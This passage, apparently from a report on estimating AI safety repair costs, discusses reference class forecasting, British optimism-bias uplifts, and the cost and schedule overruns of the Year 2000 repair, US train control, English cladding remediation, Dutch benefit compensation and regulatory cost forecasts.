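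Ansar and colleagues used statistics for this step. They found two features, known before construction, that predicted a dam's overrun: a long planned schedule and high long-term inflation in the country. They then applied their model to Diamer-Bhasha, a dam in Pakistan with an estimated cost of 894 billion rupees and a planned construction time of ten years. The model predicted an overrun of 44 percent there and 16 percent for a similar dam in the United States. The plain reference class gave a P80 uplift of 99 percent for Diamer-Bhasha, which raised the estimate to about 1.8 trillion rupees. The 44 and 99 percent figures are not directly comparable, because a P80 estimate has a 20 percent chance of being exceeded, while Ansar and colleagues put the chance of exceeding the 44 percent at four in ten.

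Another way to adjust is to ask how well estimates in the field predict outcomes at all. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a five-step version of the method that includes a judgement of this kind. The usual formula is

forecast = class average + r × (team's estimate − class average)

where r is the correlation between estimates and outcomes. Suppose similar repairs have cost $1 million on average, and a team estimates $400,000 for its own. If r is 0.5, the forecast is $700,000. If estimates in the field have been worthless, r is 0 and the forecast is simply the class average. This version works with costs instead of overrun ratios, so it suits repairs of roughly similar size.

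### Tests against other methods

Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared the method with two common alternatives, using records of real projects, and found it the most accurate for both cost and time. One alternative was Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random cost or duration for each task from ranges set by the planners and adds up the results. The other was earned value management, which projects the final cost from how much the work has cost so far.

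*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) gives more detail on this test and reviews several others. Britain's Department for Transport commissioned it from Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that had an interest in the method doing well because its database includes Flyvbjerg's. Batselier and Vanhoucke used 56 construction projects to test four reference classes, from the whole sector down to projects by the same company. The narrowest class gave the best cost forecasts. The method also ranked first for stability, but this means little because the forecast isn't revised once the project starts.

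Bayram and Al-Jibouri ran a more demanding test on 420 public buildings in Turkey. They calculated uplifts from three quarters of the buildings and checked them against the remaining quarter. The method gave the best forecasts when the starting estimate came from before the design stage, but linear regression and a simple neural network did better for estimates made after design.

In a study of infrastructure in Saudi Arabia, Allahaim and colleagues built a model that predicted overruns from the causes of earlier ones, and it outperformed reference class forecasting. Walczak and Majchrzak tried reference class forecasting on 65 projects at a chemical company and concluded that it suits only large projects that fall into uniform groups. Combining methods looks promising. Bordley found that a mixture of a reference class and a statistical model had smaller errors than either alone, though his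 data covered only eight car manufacturing projects.

Some of the evidence in the review is weaker than it looks. The review cites two studies of British offshore wind farms as support because they found that the method raises the chance of finishing on time and within budget. One of them recommended 15 percent more money and 30 percent more time. Larger budgets and longer schedules are easier to meet, so the finding doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate.

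The method usually beats ordinary planning and is most useful early, when little is known about the project. Later, a model that uses more information can beat it. Most of these tests involved construction or industry, so they are only indirect evidence about software. In a study of 399 political forecasters, those trained in probability and comparison classes made more accurate forecasts, which is some evidence that the idea works more widely.

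### Official use in Britain

In 2003 the British Treasury told government departments to correct their estimates for optimism, using data from past projects. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi calculated these corrections, called uplifts, for transport projects. From August 2004 local authorities had to use them when applying for national funds.

The first recorded use came two months later, for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for risk and optimism, making a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup, which reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the new rail uplifts of 40 and 57 percent. These gave a P50 of £357 million and a P80 of £400 million, so the promoter's total had less than an even chance of being enough. Arup thought its own figures were probably too low, because the uplifts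 came from estimates made at the decision to build and the tram plan was at a much earlier stage. Flyvbjerg, writing in 2006, counts this as a success in correcting a biased forecast, but the final cost was not yet known.

The uplifts stayed in use for many years. In a notice about the contract for the update, Contracts Finder (2019), the government's procurement website, recorded criticism that the guidance was outdated and relied on data from 2002. The new uplifts for projects at the decision to build differed from the old ones as follows:

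| Project type | P50, 2004 | P50, 2020 | P80, 2004 | P80, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Rail | 40% | 19% | 57% | 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 20% | 55% | 62% |

The rail class had grown from 46 projects to 355, and its P50 uplift fell by more than half. For a £300 million railway, the P50 allowance would have been £120 million under the old guidance and £57 million under the new. The old road uplift, by contrast, was too low if the larger sample is right, and an authority that relied on it for an 80 percent chance of staying within budget actually had a lower chance.

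The record for IT is worse. The 2004 guidance took its range of 10 to 200 percent from a 2002 report that had no underlying distribution. The 2020 update found an average overrun of 69 percent for IT projects at the earliest stage of approval, compared with the 200 percent recommended in the existing guidance. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, wrote that the 200 percent figure "may not be accurate anymore (or perhaps never was)".

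The new IT average needs care because the update removes the lowest and highest 5 percent of projects before calculating it. The resulting average overrun is 42 percent at the decision to build, well below the 73 percent in the previous section's untrimmed data.

De Reyck and colleagues reviewed the update for the ministry and found it rigorous on the whole. But they asked for the forecasts made since 2004 to be compared with the final costs, and for the new uplifts to be tested on projects that had not been used to calculate them. Surprisingly, the update contained neither check after so many years of official use. The reviewers couldn't repeat the calculations because the project data were confidential.

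The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that the uplifts and contingencies then in use had produced reasonably accurate estimates, with costs rising by an average of only 7 percent. Individual estimates could still have been far too high or too low, since errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

In 2017 the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries argued that such large uplifts distort comparisons between projects, according to TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017). This could happen if a careful estimator and a careless one receive the same uplift, which makes the careful one's project look too expensive. But leaving the estimates uncorrected also distorts comparisons, in favour of whoever was most optimistic. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, based on a close study of a budgeting process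 that used the method, argues that people can't estimate costs without bias, so trying to remove bias outright is futile. That may be true, but an uplift can still correct the total if their bias is fairly consistent.

Britain's experience is also mostly with forecasting costs. Government guidance recommends correcting schedules too, but Flyvbjerg and Budzier say this rarely happens, so there is less evidence to draw on when forecasting how long an AI repair will take.

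### One project, many classes

Every project belongs to many classes at once. A new computer system for a British ministry is an IT project, a British IT project and a public-sector project, and these classes can have very different records. The 2020 update gives two sets of uplifts that could apply to it:

| IT projects | All countries | UK only |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, P50 | 0% | 0% |
| Cost, P80 | 50% | 30% |
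| Time, P50 | 0% | 51% |
| Time, P80 | 58% | 140% |

If the ministry plans to finish in 12 months, the P80 is 19 months using projects from all countries and nearly 29 months using only British projects. The British class is more similar to the ministry's project, but its schedule figures are based on only 36 projects, compared with 1,318 in the international class.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. He treats conditional probability as the basic notion. On his view, a project has one chance of finishing within 19 months given that it is an IT project and another given that it is a British project, and neither is the single correct chance.

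Statistical tests can help decide whether two groups belong together, but they often can't settle the question. When the consultants compared the costs of British and foreign road projects, one test found no significant difference, but three others found one. Tests are even less conclusive when a group is small. Flyvbjerg and Budzier kept foreign dams in their class because the difference in average overrun, 41 percent in Canada and 99 percent elsewhere, was not statistically significant. But with only 19 Canadian dams, the test could easily miss a real difference. De Reyck and colleagues raise the same concern about the transport data.

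A narrower class usually contains fewer projects, which makes the uplift less certain. The consultants consider 20 to 30 projects enough. With 20, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true P80 runs from the thirteenth-lowest overrun to the highest. If the highest overrun is extreme, the interval will be very wide.

A manager could abuse this uncertainty. To get the British computer system approved, the manager could use the UK class for cost and the international class for time, because those are the classes with the lower P80 uplifts. Each choice would be easy to defend separately, but the resulting forecast would be an inside view even though it used outside data.

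One defence is to have someone else choose the class before seeing the estimate. Britain does this with fixed categories for its whole government, and Hong Kong has built separate classes for each government department. Fixed categories are hard to manipulate, but they can fit an unusual project badly.

Forecasters can also report the results for several plausible classes. If the uplifts are similar, as with the two samples of dams, the choice of class doesn't matter much. If they differ, as with the computer system's schedule, the decision maker learns that the forecast is less certain than it would look from any one class.

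Someone who needs a single number can weight the classes, combine their distributions, and read the P80 off the combined distribution. Averaging the separate P80s gives only a rough answer. For the computer system, the combined P80 would lie between 58 and 140 percent. The forecaster should fix the weights before calculating the result, to avoid choosing weights that give the desired answer.

The best reply is to test which similarities matter. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, interviewed 76 project managers and identified six properties that make projects similar. They then tested the forecasts on 52 real projects, using some to predict others. A model like Ansar and colleagues' does something similar by using past results to set the weight of each feature. Both approaches need many finished projects,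 which a new field doesn't have.

### When no similar project exists

Nobody has finished a commercial fusion power plant, so planners have no class of finished plants to learn from. *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) reports that STEP, the British programme to build a prototype plant, instead combines classes that share fusion's novelty and complexity: conventional nuclear power, large scientific facilities such as CERN, space missions and major transport projects. Woodruff and colleagues doubt that the risks carry over neatly from one field to another, but they see no other practical way to base the correction on evidence.

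Mixing reference classes can produce a wide range of forecasts, depending on how the planner weights them. Nuclear power plants have overrun far more than rail projects on average, so shifting weight between them can change the forecast substantially.

Giorgio Locatelli, who researches large projects, takes a stricter view of where the method works. In *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*, he argues that it does not apply to nuclear plants with radically different designs and has trouble where there are too few comparable projects, as in nuclear decommissioning. For radically different designs he recommends benchmarking, which means studying how particular characteristics of past projects affected their results. A fusion planner could use it to find out what happened to projects that had to manufacture components nobody had made before. One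 such project, an American experimental device called NCSX, was cancelled after its builders severely underestimated how hard the manufacturing would be.

Ansar and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that the method may estimate risk poorly for projects unlike any built before. They accept that this is a recognised problem but say the method is still basically useful. A mixed class can still justify rejecting a fusion budget that has no allowance for overruns, because every field in the mixture has a record of them, but it can't establish whether the right uplift is 60 percent or 120 percent. Quoting a precise P80 would hide how much the figure depends on the choice of weights.

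AI repairs probably vary in how many precedents they have. A filter is a fairly ordinary piece of software, so past IT projects are a reasonable starting point. Retraining a model to remove a harmful behaviour has fewer precedents, and a forecaster would have to mix reference classes or do without one. For projects that differ only moderately, Locatelli advises comparing construction times instead of costs, since times need no adjustment for inflation, currency or financing. Starting with time also makes sense for AI repairs because companies often announce when they found a fault and released a fix, but seldom publish what the repair cost.

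## What past safety repair programmes cost against their first estimates

Most of the projects in the last two sections built something new. A forecaster has to estimate different things for a repair, because people already depend on what is being repaired.

Unlike a railway builder, who knows how many stations the line will have, the owner of a faulty product often doesn't know how many copies have the fault, and usually has to give an estimate before anyone has finished looking. The owner must also keep the service running during the work, and take money and staff from other plans because nobody budgets for a fault they don't know about. One advantage of repairs is that engineers can inspect what they are fixing before they price the work, and nuclear decommissioning has overrun less than nuclear construction.

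The cost of a repair programme is roughly

total = number of faulty units × cost per unit + cost of searching, testing and keeping the service running

If a team has found 40 percent of the faulty units and budgets only for those, fixing all of them will cost 2.5 times its estimate, leaving aside shared costs, even if it prices each unit perfectly. If each unit also costs 1.2 times what the team expected, the overrun ratio is 3.0. An uplift taken from past building projects might correct for the higher unit cost, but it would probably not account for the units the team hasn't found, because the owners of those projects mostly knew how many things they were building.

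Government and auditors' reports on four large programmes give some idea of how much these differences matter.

### The Year 2000 repair

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900. A program that calculated a benefit from someone's length of service could have given a wrong answer or stopped.

*Getting Federal Computers Ready for 2000*, a 1997 report to Congress from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), put the cost of fixing US federal systems at $2,292 million. The estimate covered finding the faulty code, deciding whether to fix or scrap each system, making the changes, testing them, and preparing for failures. It left out upgrades that agencies would have made anyway and the federal share of repairs to state-run systems. OMB called the figures preliminary and expected more accurate ones once agencies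 had assessed their systems.

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999), testimony from the audit office that works for Congress, follows the estimates of the 24 largest agencies:

| Date | Estimated total | Ratio to first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| February 1997 | $2.3 billion | 1.0 |
| August 1997 | $3.8 billion | 1.7 |
| February 1998 | $4.7 billion | 2.0 |
| August 1998 | $6.3 billion | 2.7 |
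| February 1999 | $7.5 billion | 3.3 |
| May 1999 | $8.7 billion | 3.8 |

GAO has ten quarterly estimates, each higher than the one before. If forecasters use everything they know, their next revision should be about as likely to go down as up, so the chance of nine rises in a row would be one in 512. By early 1998 the estimate had already risen four times, so somebody could have added an allowance for the next rise.

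OMB's *11th Quarterly Report* (1999), published two weeks before the deadline, gave a total of $8.38 billion, or 3.7 times the first estimate. This total is lower than GAO's figure for May because OMB left out some costs that the agencies had reported. The ratio of 3.7 is about twice the average for the IT projects in the earlier section, but the comparison is a little unfair because those projects had reached a final investment decision, while most agencies in February 1997 were still counting their systems.

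#### What the agencies didn't know they had

John Koskinen, who chaired the President's council on the problem, said that no federal agency had a complete inventory of its computer systems beforehand, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review of lessons from the work. Under the original schedule, agencies were to finish their inventories by March 1997. OMB's *5th Quarterly Report* (1998) shows that in May 1998 the Departments of Transportation, Justice, Treasury, and Health and Human Services still hadn't finished assessing their systems. Two of those four were among the agencies with the largest increases:

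| Agency | February 1997 | May 1999 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | $91 million | $1,111 million | 12.2 |
| Treasury | $319 million | $1,900 million | 6.0 |
| Defense | $970 million | $3,660 million | 3.8 |
| The other 21 agencies | $914 million | about $2,030 million | 2.2 |

The first three agencies account for about five sixths of the total increase. The health department's figure includes $311 million that its Medicare agency expected to need if systems failed in January 2000. OMB refused to count that money, and without it the department's ratio is 8.8.

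The Defense Department also had poor information, although it wasn't on OMB's list of four. In *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, Walker (1999), the head of GAO, told senators that in April 1998 the department had lacked complete and reliable information about its systems, the connections between them, and the cost of correcting them. GAO's audits directly affected the estimates. The Air Force raised its figure from $405 million to $622 million after a GAO report (Route Fifty, *OMB pushes year 2000 cost estimate up by $785 million*, 1998).

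The list of critical systems got shorter while the cost rose. Agencies had identified 8,562 critical systems by September 1997, according to Route Fifty's *OMB cracks 2000 whip, might suspend IT funds* (1997), but the list had only 6,175 by December 1999. OMB attributed part of the drop to managers reconsidering which systems were critical. Its announcement that 99.9 percent of critical systems were ready was therefore based on a list 28 percent shorter than the 1997 one. The shorter list probably hid very little unfinished work, because agencies had also finished 97 percent of their other systems. But the drop shows that an incomplete inventory can be too long as well as too short, and the number of systems alone doesn't explain the rising cost.

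#### Work that wasn't in the plan

Much of the increase came from work other than rewriting dates. In the fall of 1998 Congress set up an emergency fund of $3.35 billion, which was more than the entire first estimate. By May 1999 civilian agencies had received about $1.7 billion of it, and their stated plans for the money were as follows:

| Planned use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Repairing, testing and installing systems | $720 million |
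| Other, mainly new personal computers and network equipment | $655 million |
| Outreach to outside organisations | $137 million |
| Independent checks of the work | $98 million |
| Contingency planning | $77 million |
| Chips inside other equipment | $36 million |

Repairing, testing and installing systems took only 42 percent of this money. Twenty-three organisations asked for money to replace computers and network equipment, which they had not originally planned to do that year. Walker reported that testing was taking between 50 and 70 percent of a repair project's time and resources.

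Some of the increase came from a change of scope. By December 1999 OMB's total included repairs to heating and air conditioning, and outreach to organisations outside the federal government, neither of which appears in its 1997 description of the costs. The ratio for the same work would therefore be somewhat lower than 3.7. Agencies would have needed most of the extra work anyway to keep their computers working in January 2000, so most of the increase looks like underestimation, but the exact split between underestimation and added scope is unknown.

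The emergency fund may also have encouraged agencies to report higher costs. Their estimates rose by $1.5 billion between November 1998 and May 1999, when the fund was already in place. GAO found that several agencies had used emergency money to make up for cuts in their ordinary budgets, and that some of the activities were unrelated to the date problem. But OMB identified only about $144 million of unrelated spending at Transportation and Treasury, so such spending can explain only a small part of the increase unless much more went unnoticed.

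Agencies also had to change their systems while using them, and they put off other work to make room for the repairs. The Medicare agency delayed seven provisions of a 1997 budget law. Congress postponed 13 tax provisions after the head of the Internal Revenue Service warned that they could interfere with the repairs. The housing department stopped integrating three critical systems. GAO said nobody knew the total volume of delayed work. The $8.38 billion does not include the cost of that delayed work.

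Even the final figure is partly an estimate. When GAO asked the 24 agencies how they had tracked their spending through 1998, seven reported actual costs, five reported a mix of actual and estimated costs, nine had not tracked actual costs separately, and three gave no information. At least three of the nine explained that nobody had required them to.

#### Outside estimates and the result

Two outside firms gave much higher estimates than the government did. *Y2000 Preparedness and Its Impact on the Federal Government* (1997), from the market research company INPUT, forecast $10.9 billion. The final cost was 0.77 times that, so INPUT was far closer than OMB. The consultancy Gartner had estimated $30 billion, a figure that a congressman quoted in the Congressional Record (1997) and said he thought was high. The final cost was 0.28 times Gartner's estimate, which was too high by almost as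 large a factor as OMB's was too low. A manager in 1997 would have had trouble telling which firm to believe.

The agencies met the deadline, though eight critical systems were still unfinished in mid-December 1999. Most of the failures in January were minor. The Defense Department couldn't process information from one satellite intelligence system until 3 January, and Medicare contractors received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099.

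### Train control on American railways

Year 2000 computer repairs had a fixed deadline, but Congress postponed the one for positive train control, a system that automatically brakes a train if it is going too fast or about to enter a section of track it should stay out of.

In September 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a stop signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month Congress ordered passenger and major freight railroads to install positive train control, which can brake a train automatically, on most main lines by the end of 2015. The existing network still worked but no longer met the legal standard, so the work resembles making an older AI model meet a new requirement.

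GAO's *Rail Safety* (2010) gave an early warning of delay, reporting that suppliers were still developing software that the railroads needed to test and run the equipment. In August 2015 the Federal Railroad Administration told Congress in its *Positive Train Control Status Report* (2015) that it expected most railroads to miss the deadline. A month later GAO found that 20 of the 29 railroads it reviewed expected to finish between one and five years late, and three had no completion date.

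Congress then moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and gave railroads that met certain conditions up to two more years. Fleming (2018), in *Positive Train Control*, told senators that many commuter railroads still had a lot of work left. All 29 commuter agencies covered by the law had finished by December 2020, according to GAO's *Commuter Rail* (2024).

The original law allowed about 7.2 years, and the work took about 12.2, a time ratio of 1.7. The railroads met the last extended deadline.

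Congress set the 2015 deadline before much of the equipment existed, and nobody had derived it from a plan for doing the work. The railroads' forecasts in 2015 look better, but they had seven years' experience by then. Most of the railroads GAO reviewed expected to finish one to five years late, and the last commuter agencies finished five years late. A regulator who sets a repair deadline for AI could also mistake the legal date for a forecast.

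A programme can run very late even when its owner knows what needs fixing. The railroads had a fairly complete inventory for positive train control because they knew where their track was. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2015) says about 60,000 miles of it needed the system. Installation was difficult because the system had more than 20 major components, many of them new, and had to work with existing signals. Each locomotive also had to communicate with the equipment of every railroad whose track it used.

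There is much less evidence on cost. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that full installation of positive train control would cost about $14 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2016), published after Congress had extended the deadline, gives the same figure. There appears to be no audited final total to compare it with, so the estimate's stability is little evidence of its accuracy.

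An estimate for installation alone would miss the cost of running train control, which is also hard to work out afterwards. Of the 26 commuter agencies that replied to GAO's later survey, 25 had added train control on top of older systems, and many couldn't easily separate the cost of running it from their other costs. The 17 that gave complete estimates spent a median of about 4 percent of their operating budgets on it in 2022, with a range from less than 1 percent to 12 percent, and 15 of them expected the cost to rise.

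Passengers and crews remained at risk during the delay. The National Transportation Safety Board counted 22 accidents between 2008 and 2018 that train control could have prevented. Some happened before Congress's original deadline, so meeting it would not have prevented them all. But the derailment at DuPont, Washington, happened in 2017, two years after that deadline, and was cited at a U.S. Senate hearing on the final deadline as the kind of accident the system can prevent.

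### Unsafe cladding in England

The Grenfell Tower fire in London killed 72 people in June 2017 and led to a search for other buildings with dangerous cladding, the outer layer fixed to a building's walls. The search was still far from complete seven years later.

By the end of September 2024, officials had identified 4,821 residential buildings at least 11 metres high with unsafe cladding (ITV News, 2024). The National Audit Office, which audits the British government's spending, thought more than 7,000 others might remain, and that the government might never find some of them. Those unidentified buildings would make up about 60 percent of the total, the upper end of the auditors' estimate. A budget for the known buildings alone would then cover about 40 percent of the work, as in the example at the start of this section.

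The National Audit Office's *Dangerous cladding* (2024) gives the housing ministry's best estimate for all the buildings as £16.6 billion, within a range of £12.6 billion to £22.4 billion. The top of the range is 1.8 times the bottom, which is a lot of uncertainty for a seven-year-old programme. It would be hard to reduce that uncertainty without finding more of the buildings.

There appears to be no early estimate for the same set of buildings, so a cost ratio can't be calculated from the time of the fire. The National Audit Office's earlier report, *Investigation into remediating dangerous cladding on high‑rise buildings* (2020), covered high-rise buildings, whereas the 2024 estimate covers all residential buildings over 11 metres. Dividing the later figure by an early budget for high-rises would mix growth in scope with growth in cost. It is clear enough, though, that the government underestimated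 the problem at first. Local Government Lawyer's *"Considerable uncertainty" around number of buildings requiring cladding remediation* quotes the auditors as saying that it "proved much bigger than the government initially understood".

The schedule has a similar gap. The National Audit Office's *Government should publish a target date for ending cladding remediation* shows that the government still had no published target date for finishing in 2024. The ministry's modelling pointed to 2035, eighteen years after the fire. Scottish Housing News' *England only 12-16% the way through its cladding replacement programme, NAO warns* puts progress over the first seven years at 12-16 percent, or about 2 percent a year. Finishing by 2035 would require nearly 8 percent a year. Early progress is often slow because owners have to inspect buildings and settle who pays, so the pace could well rise, but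 a model alone is not enough evidence for a fourfold increase.

The government had capped the taxpayers' contribution at £5.1 billion, leaving £11.5 billion for others to pay if the best estimate is right. If the total cost is at the top of the range, 35 percent above the best estimate, the others would have to pay £17.3 billion, which is 50 percent more. A planned levy on new building had not yet started, and the auditors saw a risk that taxpayers would have to pay more than the cap. Residents were still living in many of the buildings.

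### Compensation for Dutch parents

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits. It used an automated risk-scoring system to help choose whom to check. Most of the later cost came from compensating the parents rather than replacing the system. In AI safety debt terms, the exposure had turned into actual harm.

The operation began without a settled budget. The Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch national audit office, reported that a commitment connected with the affair in the 2020 accounts broke the government's accounting rules. In 2021 a government-wide overview gave a cumulative figure of €2.986 billion. Members of parliament complained that they couldn't work out the full cost, and one was trying to account for a difference of €4 billion.

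By the time the 2023 accounts were audited, the expected total had reached €8 billion, 2.7 times the 2021 figure. But if the unexplained €4 billion should have been included in the 2021 forecast, the baseline was about €7 billion and the ratio is only 1.1. Neither baseline is a true first estimate, because the operation had started the year before the 2021 forecast.

Costs grew partly because the government decided to give more. In 2021 the Algemene Rekenkamer described the operation as more generous but no faster. The generosity also led to errors, and auditors warned that some people might receive too much. This part of the increase was a change of scope, since the government could have spent less on a narrower scheme.

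The number of claimants was also uncertain because parents had to come forward. Nearly 70,000 received a decision after a full assessment, and almost 14,000 of them objected to a rejection. The operation cost about €6.9 billion through 2025, or nearly €100,000 for each parent with a decision, including those whose claims failed. That average includes administration and other payments, so it isn't what a typical parent received.

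The same ministry had to keep collecting taxes and paying benefits throughout. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026), an audit of the finance ministry for 2025, still describes correcting past mistakes as a heavy demand on the ministry's staff. Delays in the operation also affected other organisations. The Algemene Rekenkamer's audit for 2022 found that they were holding up a legal aid scheme for the parents.

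### What the four cases have in common

These are the ratios that the records support:

| Programme | Baseline | Latest figure | Cost ratio | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 repair | $2.29 billion (1997) | $8.38 billion (1999) | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Train control | About $14 billion (2015) | No audited total | Unknown | 1.7 |
| Cladding | £16.6 billion (2024) | Range of £12.6 billion to £22.4 billion | Unknown | No target date in 2024 |
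| Dutch compensation | €3 billion, perhaps €7 billion (2021) | €8 billion (2023 accounts) | 2.7, perhaps 1.1 | Unfinished |

Of the four cases, only the Year 2000 repair has both a first estimate and a nearly final cost. The cases were also chosen, so they are not a representative sample. National auditors investigate programmes that are large or in trouble, and they would rarely examine a repair that cost what its owner expected. It would therefore be a mistake to average these ratios or use them as an uplift for an AI repair.

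The cases are more useful for showing whether the budget or the deadline changes when a repair is harder than expected. The Year 2000 agencies couldn't extend their deadline, so they spent more money and postponed other work. The railroads got five more years to install train control. Most AI repairs probably resemble train control, because a company or regulator chooses the deadline and can change it. A forecast that gives only a cost or only a date may therefore look accurate even when the other overran.

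An incomplete inventory affected three of the four programmes. One inventory left out computer systems, another buildings and the third people. The same problem would arise for a company that doesn't know where all its AI systems are. One remedy is to estimate the number of faulty units separately from the cost of repairing each one. If a company checks 100 of its 2,000 units at random and finds 12 faulty, the best estimate is 240 faulty units in all. The 95 percent range runs from about 140 to 400, so the budget should cover a good deal more than 240 repairs. This works only if the company has a list to draw the sample from. A company without one needs to pay for the list first, and should treat any earlier total as provisional.

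The programmes also differed in who paid. Federal agencies repaired their own computers and could ask Congress for more money. Railroads had to pay most of the cost of meeting a standard set by Congress, and GAO warned in 2010 that commuter lines might take the money from maintenance, which could have created another safety problem. In England, a cap on the taxpayers' share left other parties with the risk of a higher bill. The Dutch government decided how generous to be and paid the bill itself. When an estimate for an AI repair changes, it is worth checking whether it changed because engineers learned something about the fault or because somebody else agreed to pay.

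## Where estimates of safety and repair costs run too high

Most of the forecasts in the last section were too low, but one outside firm's forecast for the Year 2000 repair was more than three times the final cost, and adding an uplift would have made it worse. Forecasts are also often too high in safety and environmental regulation, where government economists estimate a rule's cost before companies have to obey it. Complying with a rule often resembles AI remediation, because a company has to make a plant or product safer while still using it.

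### Forecast and actual costs of safety rules

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared regulators' cost forecasts for 25 rules with later studies of what the rules cost. Most of the rules came from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The paper counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost was within 25 percent of it or inside the agency's forecast range.

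| Forecast of | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution or risk removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The paper's abstract says six forecasts of total cost were too low, but in the detailed results six is the count for unit costs. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) later published a version with the same title covering 28 rules. In that version, 14 forecasts of total cost were too high and three were too low, so the forecasts still tended to be overestimates.

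Half of the 12 overestimates of unit cost came from state and foreign regulators. EPA and OSHA made the other six, but they also underestimated unit costs six times. Their totals ran high largely because the rules led to less work than the agencies had expected. Harrington and colleagues point out that society gets less in such cases, as well as paying less. After OSHA's 1976 rule on coke ovens, for example, companies spent far less than forecast, mainly because many did not fully comply, even though the unit cost was higher than forecast.

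In four of the 12 cases where the total cost was below the forecast, compliance differed substantially from what the agency had expected. An AI repair programme could also come in under budget if half the system owners didn't make the repairs.

Later comparisons give weaker evidence that cost forecasts generally run too high. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reports 34 comparisons from nine case studies, but 22 of them concern the benefits or effectiveness of rules. Of the 12 that concern costs, ten forecasts were too high and two too low. The ten overestimates come from only three studies. One study accounts for five, all for household appliance energy standards, and another accounts for four, all for a single water treatment loan programme in four states.

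The appliance study may also have missed some costs. It found that front-loading washing machines were cheaper than the government had forecast, but a court settlement later compensated owners of such machines for mould damage.

*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 major EPA rules. It is a working paper, not an official agency review, though two of the three researchers worked at the EPA. They could compare total costs for only three rules, and judged that the EPA's forecasts were probably too high for two and about right for the third. Its estimates of unit costs were probably too high for four rules and too low for two. The researchers couldn't tell from this evidence whether EPA forecasts generally run high or low.

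Companies complied differently than the EPA had expected under 10 of the 13 rules studied. One of these rules limited pollution from car painting. The EPA expected most plants to install expensive equipment to clean their exhaust, but the manufacturers changed the paint instead, which cost much less.

### Whether the counts show bias

In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), EPA economist Simpson reviewed ten surveys of regulatory cost forecasts, all of which found more overestimates than underestimates. He argued that such counts can mislead because unbiased forecasts could produce the same pattern.

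Suppose a rule's total cost is the cost per plant times the number of plants. The two vary independently, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and its maximum, which is set to 1. The average total is 0.25, but the median is only about 0.19, because the few cases where both numbers are high pull up the average. A forecaster who always gives the correct average will be too high about 60 percent of the time. The other forecasts will be too low by larger amounts on average, so the errors balance.

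When costs are skewed in the same way, a forecaster who gives the most likely cost will usually be too low, as in the earlier transport example. So a regulator who forecasts the average cost and a planner who forecasts the most likely cost could be equally honest, even though the regulator would usually overestimate and the planner would usually underestimate.

Skew of this size probably doesn't explain all of the regulators' record. In Simpson's example, 14 forecasts that missed by more than 25 percent would include, on average, about 8.5 overestimates and 5.5 underestimates. Harrington and colleagues found 12 overestimates and two underestimates, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time in the example. However, real costs could be more skewed than the example, and the 25 rules were not a random sample.

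Simpson also warns against averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, an unbiased forecast is $100 million. Dividing that forecast by the actual cost gives 2.0 or 0.67, which average 1.33, so the forecast looks a third too high. The overrun ratio, which divides the actual cost by the forecast, avoids this because it gives 0.5 or 1.5, which average 1.0.

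For a better test, Simpson fitted a line relating actual to forecast costs for 18 rules from the United States, Canada, Britain and the Netherlands. Unbiased forecasts should give a slope of 1 and an intercept of zero. He got a slope of 0.948, with a standard error of 0.084, and an intercept close to zero. These results are consistent with no bias, but a slope as low as 0.8 would also fit the data, so the test could easily miss a moderate tendency to overestimate.

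Individual forecasts were often far off, with overrun ratios from about 0.09 to 4.8. Even if regulators are right on average, someone budgeting for a single rule can't rely on the regulator's estimate.

### Why regulators' forecasts run high

Companies often find a cheaper method once they have to comply. The direct costs of OSHA's rule on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastic, were only 20 to 25 percent of the forecast. Within a year of the rule, a company had begun selling a process that removed more of the gas during production. In another case, officials expected a limit on a pesticide residue to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers changed their practices after the limit took effect and had to destroy only three cows.

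Flexible rules leave the most room for overestimates. Eight of the rules that Harrington and colleagues studied used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, and regulators overestimated the costs of at least seven. Because such rules were a tiny fraction of all regulation at the time, the researchers worried that including so many had tilted their sample towards overestimates.

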